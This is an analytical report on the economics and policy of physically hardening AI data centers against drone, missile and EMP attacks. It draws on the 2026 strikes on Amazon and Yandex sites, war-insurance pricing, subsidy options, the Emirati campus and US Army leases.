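Chip prices don't change the cost of hardening, only the spending it is compared with. The $40 million in the table is close to Jensen Huang's figure for Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt of Vera Rubin, while the $20 million assumes that prices fall by about a quarter. If chips were cheaper, hardening would cost more relative to chip spending, but the chips being protected would also be worth less.

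Rack density hardly matters here because the halls are a small part of the deep site, but it matters much more if the owner protects only the halls.

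## Whether the owner would pay

Hardening is worth buying if it costs less per year than the losses it is likely to prevent. At the middle-case prices, a drone-resistant building has to cut the expected yearly loss by 0.3 percent of the site's value, and a site in deep rock with its own power plant has to cut it by more than 4 percent. An owner in the Persian Gulf could reasonably pay for some concrete, but the attacks so far do not justify deep rock for a site in Texas.

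### The break-even test

Protection pays for itself if:

annual cost of protection < yearly probability of attack × share of the loss it prevents × value at risk

Suppose hardening adds $5 billion to the cost of a site. At a capital recovery factor of 0.13, that is $650 million a year. Suppose also that $44 billion is at risk, which was Epoch AI's 2025 price for a gigawatt of server power. To break even, hardening must reduce the expected yearly loss by $650 million, or about 1.5 percent of the site's value. If it would save half of that value in an attack, the yearly chance of an attack would have to be 3 percent. If it would save only a tenth, the chance would have to be 15 percent.

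The table applies the test to a gigawatt of IT power worth $38 billion. The last two columns show how likely an attack must be each year for the owner to break even.

| Protection | Annual cost, million dollars | Required cut in yearly loss | Chance of attack, if a tenth of the site is saved | Chance of attack, if half is saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone-proof concrete, halls only | 26 | 0.07% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
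| Pulse shield | 104 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Drone-resistant building | 117 | 0.3% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Cavern for halls, electrical rooms and pumps | 143 | 0.4% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Cut-and-cover with power plant | 1,130 | 3.0% | 30% | 6% |
| Deep rock with power plant | 1,590 | 4.2% | 42% | 8% |

These figures leave out delay. If a cavern delays the site by 15 months, the required cut rises to 2.7 percent for the small cavern and 6.5 percent for the full deep-rock site.

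The $38 billion is the price of a new site, but the value at risk changes over time. Halfway through their life, the chips are worth perhaps $13 billion instead of $26 billion. An owner who needs two years to rebuild also loses about $11 billion from the delay. The two corrections nearly cancel out, leaving about $36 billion at risk.

The test also assumes that the owner can bear a large loss. Amazon, which plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, could survive the destruction of one site. A smaller company with a single campus and heavy debts might not, so it should be willing to pay more than the formula gives.

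### The strikes on Amazon and Yandex

Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026 and landed near one in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones," groups of data centers that are meant to fail independently. The strikes affected all three zones in the Emirates, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of them (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Damage in several zones had also taken the Bahrain region offline, and customers lost data there too, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*.

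Most customers had restarted in other regions by then, using backups or data they could still reach. Those who had made no copies beforehand had fewer options. In Bahrain, customers of the database company MongoDB could neither move their workloads nor restore them from backups through the damaged region, according to the company's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).

On the night of October 7, Ukrainian drones set fire to a Yandex data center in Sasovo and halted it completely. The site housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). On October 9, a strike on a second data center, in Kaluga, disabled several modules, and two days later Yandex said that a third, in Vladimir, had shut down. Within a week, Ukraine had hit three of the company's six data centers, according to Antoniuk's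 *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026).

After the first strike, Yandex moved work to its other sites but warned that customers might not be able to add capacity, according to Antoniuk (2026), *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*. Two of those sites were then hit. The Council on Foreign Relations says the supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace because of export controls. An owner that cannot easily replace its chips stands to lose more than their purchase price.

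### Why the odds differ in Texas and Inner Mongolia

For attacks by another state, the yearly probability has two parts:

chance of a war that reaches the site × chance that the site is hit during the war

The Yandex strikes are some evidence about the second part, since Ukraine hit half of the company's data centers in a week once it chose to attack. They are almost no evidence about the first part, because Russia and Ukraine had already been at war for more than four years. The Amazon sites were likewise within easy range of a country that the United States was already attacking.

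A site in Texas is thousands of kilometers from any state likely to attack it, and a strike there would risk war with a nuclear power. That risk also protects a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia, although American bombers and missiles could reach it. But deterrence can fail, and distance protects less than it used to. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia, which also has nuclear weapons, using drones it had hidden in trucks.

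If a war gave each site a 50 percent chance of being hit, and each hit destroyed a tenth of the site, a drone-resistant building would pay for itself only if the chance of such a war were at least about 6 percent a year. That seems far too high for Texas but is plausible in the Gulf. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers would be targets if the fighting resumed, and Jack Kennedy, an analyst at S&P Global, expects the risk of escalation to stay high without a broader agreement.

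The lack of attacks on American AI sites doesn't settle the question either. Suppose 30 large sites have each operated for three years without an attack. By a common statistical rule, the attack rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 90, or about 3 percent per site per year. Even that limit assumes attacks on different sites are independent, but a war could bring attacks on many of them at once.

Owners far from a war face other threats. Insurers consider drones and missiles in parts of the Middle East but might look at riots and civil unrest elsewhere, according to Tim Brewer of Synthetik, a firm that models such risks (Musselwhite, 2026, *Re/insurers seek more advanced PVT risk models for data centres*). Pool Re, which reinsures British insurers against terrorism, expects any terrorist attack on a British data center to come from an individual or small cell using simple methods such as arson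 or a vehicle (*Terrorism Threat to Data Centres*, 2026). Fences and guards help against these methods and cost far less than a cavern.

Commercial drones are a harder case. Jerry Smith of the advisory firm Blackthorn, whom Benyon quotes, warns that saboteurs could use them against a few key components. Screens and spare transformers address that threat without requiring a new building.

### What insurance covers

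Most commercial property policies exclude war, as Hart Energy (2026) notes. Insurers can pay for occasional fires out of many customers' premiums, but a war can destroy many insured buildings at once. Owners therefore have to buy separate cover for war and political violence.

In the Gulf, this cover became much more expensive within weeks. In *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026), Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon said that a $100 million policy that cost $250,000 a year before the war now cost $5 million. The most cover a developer could buy for one data center had fallen from $3 billion to about $100 million. *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (Business Insurance, 2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings put the price for Gulf real estate at 6 to 8 percent of the property's value, up from well below 1 percent.

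*PRI market pauses accepting new Gulf political violence risks* (Abbott, 2026) reported that some underwriters had stopped accepting new risks in key Gulf states by March 4. By July they were returning unevenly. *PV&T reinsurance market contended with ‘unusually dynamic’ environment at July 1* (Wells, 2026) reported that many reinsurers still declined Western-owned property and that small policies for single sites were easier to place than large ones. The price of war cover for ships fell from 4.5 to 6 percent of hull value just before the June peace deal to 3 to 4 percent after it, according to S&P Global. That was still more than ten times the prewar rate, even though ships, unlike data centers, can leave a danger zone.

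Insurers also lack the money to cover large AI sites against war. Worldwide, they collect $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year in premiums for war, terrorism and political violence cover, and they expect the Middle East war to cost them $2 billion to $3 billion, according to *Strait of Hormuz* (Howden Re, 2026). One destroyed gigawatt site would cost as much as 19 to 25 years of those premiums. Even against ordinary risks, up to half the value of a hyperscale campus may be uninsured, according to *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026).

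An insurance policy may not pay out in every war. Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026) advises owners to check whether a policy excludes certain countries or conflicts between states, and whether the insurer can cancel it.

### What insurance prices imply about the risk

The price of insurance is a rough guide to the expected loss, though it includes the insurer's profit and rises when insurance is scarce. If an owner paid 5 percent in one year of war out of every five and 0.25 percent in the other four, the average would be 1.2 percent a year. That is well above the 0.3 percent that a drone-resistant building costs and well below the 3 percent for cut-and-cover with a power plant.

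But 5 percent is probably too high for a whole gigawatt site. A $100 million policy would pay out in full after almost any serious strike, even if most of the site survived, so its price may reflect the chance of a hit rather than the share of the site a hit would destroy. If each hit destroys a tenth of the site, the average expected loss falls to 0.12 percent. Concrete around the halls could still pay for itself if it prevented more than about half of the loss, but concrete around the other rooms and equipment would not.

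### Would an insurer charge less for a hardened building?

Insurers have good reason to distinguish between strong and weak buildings. Global Reinsurance reports that Synthetik found damage is usually local if a weapon explodes outside a data center but can spread through much of it if the weapon penetrates the building. Synthetik wants underwriters to consider roofs and walls as well as location. Wells reports that insurers with experience in the region are already more willing to cover "well-protected risks."

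The clearest precedent for a discount is in terrorism insurance, where Pool Re (2022) offered 10 percent off to organizations that met its security criteria. Some insurers also include a small grant for safety improvements in the price of a policy, according to Facilities Dive.

A similar discount on war cover would barely help pay for concrete, because the policies are so small:

| Amount insured and price | Yearly cost of cover | Saving from a 10% discount |
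|---|---|---|
| $100 million at 5% | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| $38 billion at 0.25% | $95 million | $9.5 million |
| $38 billion at 5% | $1.9 billion | $190 million |

A drone-resistant building costs $117 million a year. The discount would pay for this only in the last row, and nobody sells that much war cover for one site. Hardening might be more useful for getting cover at all, especially if lenders insist on it.

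### Other ways to spend the money

**Off-site copies** are by far the cheapest measure. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing 10 petabytes elsewhere costs $2.4 million a year. Copies do not protect the chips, and the Amazon strikes showed that the copies should be kept in a different region.

**Spare capacity** lets the owner keep working after an attack, but it is expensive if it sits idle. An idle gigawatt costs $6.8 billion a year, so 100 megawatts of unused chips cost $680 million a year, nearly six times as much as a drone-resistant building for the whole site. An owner can reduce this cost by using the spare chips for work that can wait.

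**Several smaller sites** limit what one attack can destroy. The table compares them with hardening by the total cost of a gigawatt divided by the megawatts whose chips survive. The costs include an assumed increase in construction costs of 5 percent for five sites and 10 percent for ten, to pay for extra substations, roads and guards. Drone-proof concrete saves 90 percent of the chips from drones but none from missiles, and rock saves all of them from both.

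| One gigawatt of IT power | Total cost, billion dollars | Cost per surviving megawatt if drones can destroy one ordinary site | Cost per surviving megawatt if missiles can destroy three ordinary sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One surface site | 38.0 | Nothing survives | Nothing survives |
| Five surface sites | 38.6 | $48 million | $97 million |
| Ten surface sites | 39.2 | $44 million | $56 million |
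| One drone-resistant site | 38.9 | $43 million | Nothing survives |
| Halls, electrical rooms and pumps in rock | 39.1 | $39 million | $39 million |
| Deep rock with power plant | 50.2 | $50 million | $50 million |

The small cavern looks best, but its chips may sit idle until crews repair the coolers and power supply outside. Undamaged surface sites can keep running if the grid does. A 15-month delay would add about $7 million per megawatt to the cost of each rock design. Ten surface sites would then be cheaper than the small cavern if the attacker can destroy only one of them.

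The distance between sites matters as much as the number of sites. Yandex had six data centers, but Ukrainian drones could reach at least three. Widely separated sites would be safer, though a company would need fast links between them to use all the chips for one training run.

**A safer location** can save the owner money if it is chosen before construction. Moving a planned site from the Gulf to a place where the expected loss is 2 percentage points lower saves $0.76 million per megawatt a year. At a capital recovery factor of 0.13, that saving justifies spending up to $5.8 million more per megawatt on construction. Prices within the United States and Canada alone differ by more than $14 million per megawatt, so some safe places are too expensive and others cost less than the original site. The move is harder for cloud companies whose customers need their data nearby or must keep it in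 the country.

**Air defense** costs roughly as much as concrete. By a commonly cited estimate, a Patriot battery with its missiles costs about $1.1 billion, or $1.1 million per megawatt for a gigawatt site. That excludes crews and replacement missiles. Each replacement costs about $4 million and may have to stop a drone worth tens of thousands of dollars. The Emirates had Patriots in March, but drones still reached Amazon's buildings. Private companies generally cannot buy such weapons, so this option depends on a government.

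The need for air defense is also a reason not to disperse data centers, because ten distant sites might need ten batteries. Kitson (2026) reports in *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets* that Mehdi Paryavi, who founded the think tank International Data Center Authority, therefore recommends that Europe concentrate its data centers in heavily secured zones. Paryavi does not estimate the cost. Concentration makes sense only if the defenses work, since a failure would expose everything in the zone.

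### Why a company may spend too little

Customers rarely pay extra for protection against war. They can pay for reliability, and contracts often penalize operators for ordinary outages. Insurance Times reports an estimate by the insurer Parametrix that a 45-minute failure at a 100-megawatt data center with $144 million in annual rent could cost the operator $24 million in credits. That gives operators a strong reason to buy batteries, but contracts commonly excuse them when war causes the failure.

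Much of the damage from an attack falls on people other than the data center's owner. The Yandex strikes interrupted payments and deliveries across Russia, but the company's shares fell only about 4 percent after news of the second strike, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). Amazon reportedly gave customers about $150 million in credits, according to Yahoo Finance's *Amazon loses $150M after drones hit its data centers*. Amazon's cloud business currently brings in that much revenue in about eight hours. The credits don't include the cost of repairs or measure what the lost data was worth to customers.

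If a strike would cost the owner $3.8 billion, a drone-resistant building pays for itself once the yearly chance of attack reaches 3.1 percent. If the strike would cost outsiders another $3.8 billion, the building is worth its cost to society at half that chance. When the chance is between those two levels, the owner can rationally refuse to build it even though society as a whole would benefit.

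The same problem arises within a single site when a developer owns the building and a tenant owns the chips. For a developer who counts only the $12 billion building, drone-proof concrete pays for itself only if it cuts the yearly loss by 1 percent of the building's value, three times the percentage required for an owner of both. The tenant could agree to a higher rent, but might prefer a cheaper building elsewhere.

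Competition also discourages hardening. The two-month delay assumed for a drone-resistant building costs about as much as the concrete. A company that accepts the delay is certain to fall two months behind its rivals, to guard against an attack that may never come. None would fall behind if they all hardened their sites, but no company can make the others do so.

However, an attacker who sees a hardened site may choose a weaker one nearby, which gives an owner a reason to be slightly better protected than the neighbors. That protects the owner's chips but does little to reduce the total damage, and in a region already under attack it could lead companies to spend more on concrete than they would if they planned together.

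## Whether a government would pay

A government has reason to pay for hardening when an attack would cost the country much more than it would cost the owner. A subsidy of about $0.3 billion per gigawatt could be enough for a drone-resistant building, according to the estimate below. Building a data center deep in rock makes sense only if losing it would be a national disaster.

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest toward hardening a large AI campus, but it has not settled the design, and the cost is unknown. The US Army is leasing land to data center developers and wants backup power in return. Its public notice for the first leases sets no standard for protection against blasts or electromagnetic pulses.

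### How much money is missing

Suppose a drone-resistant building would prevent all the losses from the strike that costs the owner $3.8 billion and outsiders another $3.8 billion. If the chance of attack is 2 percent a year, the protection is worth $76 million a year to the owner and $76 million to everyone else. The building costs $117 million a year, which is $41 million more than the protection is worth to the owner, so the owner will not build it.

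At a capital recovery factor of 0.13, $41 million a year equals about $315 million upfront, or 35 percent of the protection's cost. A state that pays $41 million a year gets $76 million a year in avoided losses.

The subsidy is useful only within a certain range of risk. Above 3.1 percent a year the owner should build without help. The lower limit depends on how much outsiders would lose:

lowest useful chance of attack = $117 million ÷ ($3.8 billion + loss to outsiders)

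| Loss to outsiders | Chance of attack at which the building is worth its cost to the country |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% a year |
| $3.8 billion | 1.5% |
| $10 billion | 0.8% |
| $38 billion | 0.3% |

Nobody has measured these outside losses well, but they are probably growing. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that US federal agencies have documented more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI, in which a system's output is the main basis for important decisions. If an attack destroyed many sites at once, the losses could also last for years, because factories might need that long to make replacement chips even if an insurer paid for them.

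Housing a data center in deep rock with its own power plant costs $1.59 billion a year. If this saves half of a $38 billion site and the chance of attack is 1 percent a year, the expense is justified only if an attack would also cost outsiders about $140 billion. A government might believe that about a computing center that runs its armed forces, but it is much harder to believe about an ordinary cloud site.

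### Six ways to pay

A **grant** is the simplest instrument, and its cost is known in advance. The government pays the $315 million when the concrete is finished and has no further obligation.

Tax relief can serve the same purpose, but a faster deduction would provide only a little over a third of what the owner needs. American companies normally deduct the cost of a commercial building over 39 years. Deducting $900 million of hardening at once would save $189 million at the 21 percent federal rate. The tax savings from ordinary deductions are worth about $72 million today at 6 percent interest, so the gain is $117 million. A tax credit of 35 percent would cover the full amount the owner needs.

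With a **guaranteed purchase**, the state buys computing power at a price that covers the protection. A gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, so a tenth of its capacity costs $850 million. The state would have to pay 5 percent more than that to cover the $41 million shortfall, and nearly three times the ordinary cost to cover deep rock. A long contract also makes it easier for a developer to borrow, but it ties the state to a price for computing power, which gets cheaper every year.

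Under **direct ownership**, a government could own the cavern without owning the chips. A cavern for the halls, electrical rooms and pumps of a one-gigawatt data center costs about $1.5 billion. A company that has to earn 13 percent a year on that sum needs $195 million a year in rent, while a state that borrows at 3 percent and repays over 30 years needs only $77 million a year. The tenant saves about $52 million a year by not building a surface shell, so the state could charge that much in rent and lose only $25 million a year. Taxpayers would also bear the risk of bad rock, cost overruns and a tenant who leaves.

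A state could insure data centers in places like the Gulf, where private insurers have left gaps in coverage. If it insured a whole $38 billion site and expected to lose 1 percent of that value a year, it would charge $380 million a year. Protection that halved the expected loss would save the owner $190 million a year in premiums, more than the protection would cost.

State insurance encourages owners to harden their data centers only if the price reflects the risk. Israel compensates owners for direct war damage from a state fund, which spares them a ruinous loss but gives them little financial reason to build stronger walls. The United States charged for war damage coverage in 1942, when its War Damage Corporation sold policies through private insurers. It collected far more in premiums than it paid in claims because enemy forces hardly reached the American mainland. A state that insured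 several AI campuses within range of an enemy could not count on claims staying that low.

Finally, a **building rule** puts the whole cost on the owner. It also solves the problem of competition, because every company in the country has to accept the same expense and delay. Companies could still build abroad, but a rule that adds $0.9 million per megawatt probably wouldn't drive many away, since construction prices already vary by much more than that between places. A rule that required building in deep rock would double the cost of construction, and many companies would leave.

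### What shelters and telephone lines cost their owners

Several countries already make private builders pay for protection against war, though the rules protect people rather than machines.

Finland requires most new residential and office buildings of at least 1,200 square meters to have a shelter, which the owner pays for. The shelter takes up about 2 percent of the floor area, and commonly quoted estimates put its cost at a few percent of the building's price. In peacetime residents use it for storage or as a gym. The burden would be similar for an AI site if drone-proof concrete protected only the computer halls, which take up about a ninth of the floor. The concrete would add about 2 percent to the site's construction cost.

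Switzerland lets many property owners pay a fee instead of building a shelter, and local authorities spend the money on shared shelters. The same arrangement could suit data centers. The owner of a remote site in Wyoming would pay into a fund for hardening the sites that matter most or face the most danger, instead of hardening its own.

Israel has required a reinforced room in new homes since the early 1990s. For older apartment blocks, it let developers who strengthened a building and added protected rooms build extra apartments on top and sell them. The state spent little, but the scheme worked best in and around Tel Aviv, where apartments are expensive, and did much less for poorer towns near the borders, some of which face more rockets.

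Singapore splits the cost. Builders of new homes include household shelters, while the government pays for public shelters in subway stations.

An AI company has little use for extra apartments, but it would value opening a data center sooner. At the Carnegie study's rate, opening a month earlier is worth about $450 million to the owner of a gigawatt site. A government that could speed up a permit or grid connection by two months would therefore give the owner a benefit worth about $900 million, the full price of the drone-resistant design, without spending any cash. However, moving one site up the grid queue usually delays another.

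The closest industrial precedent is the American telephone network. In the 1960s AT&T, then a regulated monopoly, laid transcontinental cables with underground stations designed to survive a nearby nuclear attack. The Defense Department leased lines and switching centers for its own network, AUTOVON. Regulators also let AT&T earn a return on its investments through its rates, so ordinary callers probably paid for part of the hardening. AI companies can't pass on the cost as easily, because customers can switch to a competitor that hasn't hardened its data centers.

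### The Emirati campus

Planners in the United Arab Emirates wanted to put five gigawatts of data centers on one 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi, but they began to reconsider soon after Iran's attacks on the Gulf states in 2026. The fullest account is a September Reuters report, published in The Straits Times and based on six unnamed sources.

| Part of the plan | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|
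| First gigawatt, called Stargate UAE | Under construction since 2025, with 200 megawatts due in 2026. Work continues, with changes to protect it from air attack |
| Remaining four gigawatts | Likely to go to several sites across the country |
| Interceptors and jamming equipment | Part of the redesign, according to three sources |
| Blast-resistant concrete, backup power and backup cooling | Likely, according to one source |
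| Underground halls, and mountain sites for military data | Under consideration |
| Final plan, cost and schedule | Unknown |

Only the first gigawatt is clearly going ahead, and it is also the most exposed. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked.

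It is unclear who would pay for the protection, partly because the owner and the state are so closely tied. G42, which leads the project, belongs to the business empire of Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners, but Reuters does not report how the cost is divided among them. According to the American Security Project, no legal framework sets out the American government's security obligations toward private American-linked AI sites abroad.

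The Emirati state has more at stake than the buildings. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the first gigawatt could connect every government agency in the country to the most advanced AI models. The Gulf states have also promoted themselves to investors as safe places to do business. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, told Reuters that every country in the region would look for ways to reduce the risk and reassure its partners. Dubai's new main airport could also include some underground facilities, according to Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*.

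At the middle prices used here, drone-resistant buildings for all five gigawatts would add $4.5 billion. Caverns for the halls, electrical rooms and pumps of the last four gigawatts would add $4.4 billion. Local labor costs and rock conditions could change both figures substantially. Most of the country is flat desert. Its mountains are in the north and northeast, so caverns would need new power lines and network links.

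If the planners chose five locations, a Patriot battery for each would cost another $5.5 billion in total, more than the concrete.

### What the US Army asks of its tenants

The Army takes almost the opposite approach. In January 2026 it invited bids to build commercial data centers at four bases on 50-year leases. According to the U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), each project must be viable without any Army contribution, and the Army aims to maximize its financial return. Developers must follow ordinary building codes.

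In March the Army picked two companies for exclusive negotiations, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle would build data centers on 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne would build on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The companies would finance everything, with no upfront cost to taxpayers. The selections were conditional, and the lease terms were not yet settled.

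The Army's bidding rules leave protection largely to the developer. Bidders had to submit a plan for cyber, physical and supply chain risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. They also had to pay for fencing, police and fire protection and plan at least 100 megawatts of on-site power, according to the consulting firm Strategic Partnerships. None of these rules requires a hardened building. The Army could still add requirements to the leases, but it did not advertise any.

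By May the Army had not finished its anti-terrorism and force protection assessments for Fort Bliss, according to Army representatives cited in *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center* (Escobar, 2026). The data center site is right against the base's fence, next to homes. Escobar, the local member of Congress, asked for a classified briefing on the threats and for a location farther from residents.

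The letter also mentions a possible campus size of nearly 2.5 gigawatts. Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* gives an expected cost of $2 billion for each of the two projects. At $12 million per megawatt, excluding chips, $2 billion would pay for about 170 megawatts, so it can cover only a first stage of a campus that large.

In return for the land, the Army is to receive a share of the computing power for its weapons and decision systems, according to The Washington Times (2026), so it has a direct interest in whether the servers survive. But the land alone gives it little to bargain with. At an assumed $250,000 an acre, the Fort Bliss site would be worth $346 million, and rent at 6 percent would be $21 million a year. Waiving all the rent would cover less than a fifth of the cost of drone-resistant construction for one gigawatt. The solicitation also requires rent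 of at least fair market value, in cash or in kind, so the Army could not provide the land for free.

The Army has been stricter about electricity. In June it invited bids for power plants at seven bases that would supply the public grid in normal times and keep essential base operations running for at least 14 days in an outage, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*. In November it offered 25-year leases on land at nine bases for power plants and data centers, and said it would discard proposals for data centers alone, according to Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026). The 14-day requirement also applies to the November offer, according to Udinmwen's *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (2026).

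Those 14 days of power are for the base. If a base needs 50 megawatts (an assumption), that is about 4 percent of what a gigawatt AI site draws, and the servers could still lose power. But under the rule, developers build power plants, which are among the most expensive parts of a hardened site. The Army could then ask for drone-proof shelters around the generators, which would cost $1.3 million to $3.8 million per megawatt of IT power if the plant can supply the whole site.

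The U.S. Air Force has offered land at five bases for mainly commercial data centers but does not promise to use them itself, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. It wants the right to buy a site's power first in an outage. Where possible, it will move the base fence so that workers can reach the data center without passing through base security. A data center on military land may therefore be no better guarded than one on private land nearby.

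### Proposals to require pulse protection by law

American law could require protection against EMP. In *Congress should stop researching data center threats and start protecting them*, published in The Hill in early 2025, Annie Chestnut Tutor and Wilson Beaver of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposed amending the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act. The amendment would add EMP, solar storms and "specific hardening standards" to the act's minimum requirements. They hoped Congress would make the change in the 2026 defense bill and consider paying to retrofit existing sites.

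The act sets requirements for federal agencies' data centers, so the change would probably not cover a private campus such as Stargate in Texas, although it was expected to cover all new data centers. For the sites the act does cover, the General Services Administration can already impose "any other requirements" it considers appropriate, so it could require EMP protection without a new law.

Private AI sites still had no general federal standard for physical security in June 2026, when the American Security Project called for one. The government's 2025 AI plan had promised standards for high-security data centers used by the military and intelligence agencies, but no agency had produced them. The 2026 defense act ordered a study, due in December 2026, on deterring cyberattacks against defense data systems. Earlier attempts to protect the power grid by law give little reason to expect quick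 action. In 2010 the House passed a bill covering electromagnetic pulse (EMP) threats to the grid, but the Senate never passed it.

The American Security Project wants the president to make AI data centers the country's seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, which would put one agency in charge of their security. It also points to a bill, H.R. 5927, that would extend the Defense Production Act to designated AI projects. That act lets the president support important industries with loans and purchase commitments, so extending it could let the government help pay for hardening as well as require it.

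A rule requiring AI data centers to protect against EMP would cost about $0.8 billion per gigawatt in the middle case. It would save the chips, but lawmakers would need a matching rule for generators or the grid to keep the chips running.

### Why a treasury might refuse

Defense money is limited, and concrete around a data center protects only that data center. The $12.2 billion needed to put one gigawatt of data center capacity in deep rock would buy about 11 Patriot batteries, which can defend cities and be moved as threats change. Drone-resistant construction compares better because it costs less than one battery per gigawatt.

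Most attackers would also choose an easier method than a missile. The American Security Project cites surveys in which breaches by insiders are five times as common as those by outsiders, and says that protesters have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment. It estimates that cyber and physical defenses for data centers across the United States will need only $2 billion in extra money by 2030. Spending all of that on drone resistance would protect about two gigawatts of data center capacity and leave nothing for guards, background checks or network security.

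The companies can also afford to pay, since drone-resistant buildings would add only about 2 percent to the cost of a site. Some would take the grant for buildings they would have built without it. If half the recipients did this, each additional hardened gigawatt would cost taxpayers $630 million instead of $315 million. The waste would be greatest in the most dangerous places, because owners there have the strongest reasons to build without a grant.

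Public spending can also push up prices, as it apparently did for some of Ukraine's transformer shelters. American voters may object to such spending. In an August poll that Cook cites, about three in five adults opposed new data centers in their area.

### Would a bunker alarm rival states?

Some strategists would object to deep burial even if it were free, because Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if rivals can sabotage each other's data centers. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* says a stable arrangement also needs clear rules for escalation, openness about AI infrastructure and data centers built away from cities. On this view, states should agree not to fortify their sites. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972 to limit missile defenses so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other.

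One argument for government funding is that weak sites tempt an enemy to strike first. If a few missiles could wipe out a country's AI program, a rival might use them early in a crisis. Sites that could survive an attack would leave the rival little to gain from striking and give the owner time to check whether a warning is real. Nuclear powers put missiles in silos and submarines for much the same reason.

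A simple example shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose that stopping a rival's project is worth $100 billion to an attacker, and that retaliation would cost the attacker $40 billion. If an attack has an 80 percent chance of success, its expected value is 80 − 40 = $40 billion. If burial cuts the chance to 20 percent, the expected value is 20 − 40 = −$20 billion, so the finished bunker deters the attack. But an attacker that sees the digging knows that its best chance will disappear once the bunker is finished. A gigawatt of capacity in deep rock could take six to ten years to build, and the danger is greatest during construction, before the bunker offers any protection.

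The comparison with missile silos is also weak because a protected missile can wait for years without threatening anyone who does not attack first, while a protected AI project keeps improving its models. If rivals fear what those models will do, the project's survival is what worries them, and they may turn to cyberattacks or spies instead of a physical attack. A bunker full of ordinary government services does not pose this problem, but outsiders would find it hard to tell the two kinds of bunker apart.

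Drone-proof concrete changes this balance very little, because a major power could still destroy the site. An agreement could therefore allow concrete on the surface and restrict deep caverns. Satellites would help check compliance, because building a gigawatt data center to the full deep-rock design would leave more than 5 million cubic meters of rock to dump. Burying only the computer halls would mean digging out less than 300,000 cubic meters, which a state could more easily pass off as a mine or road tunnel. Inspectors would then have to look for the power lines and heat.
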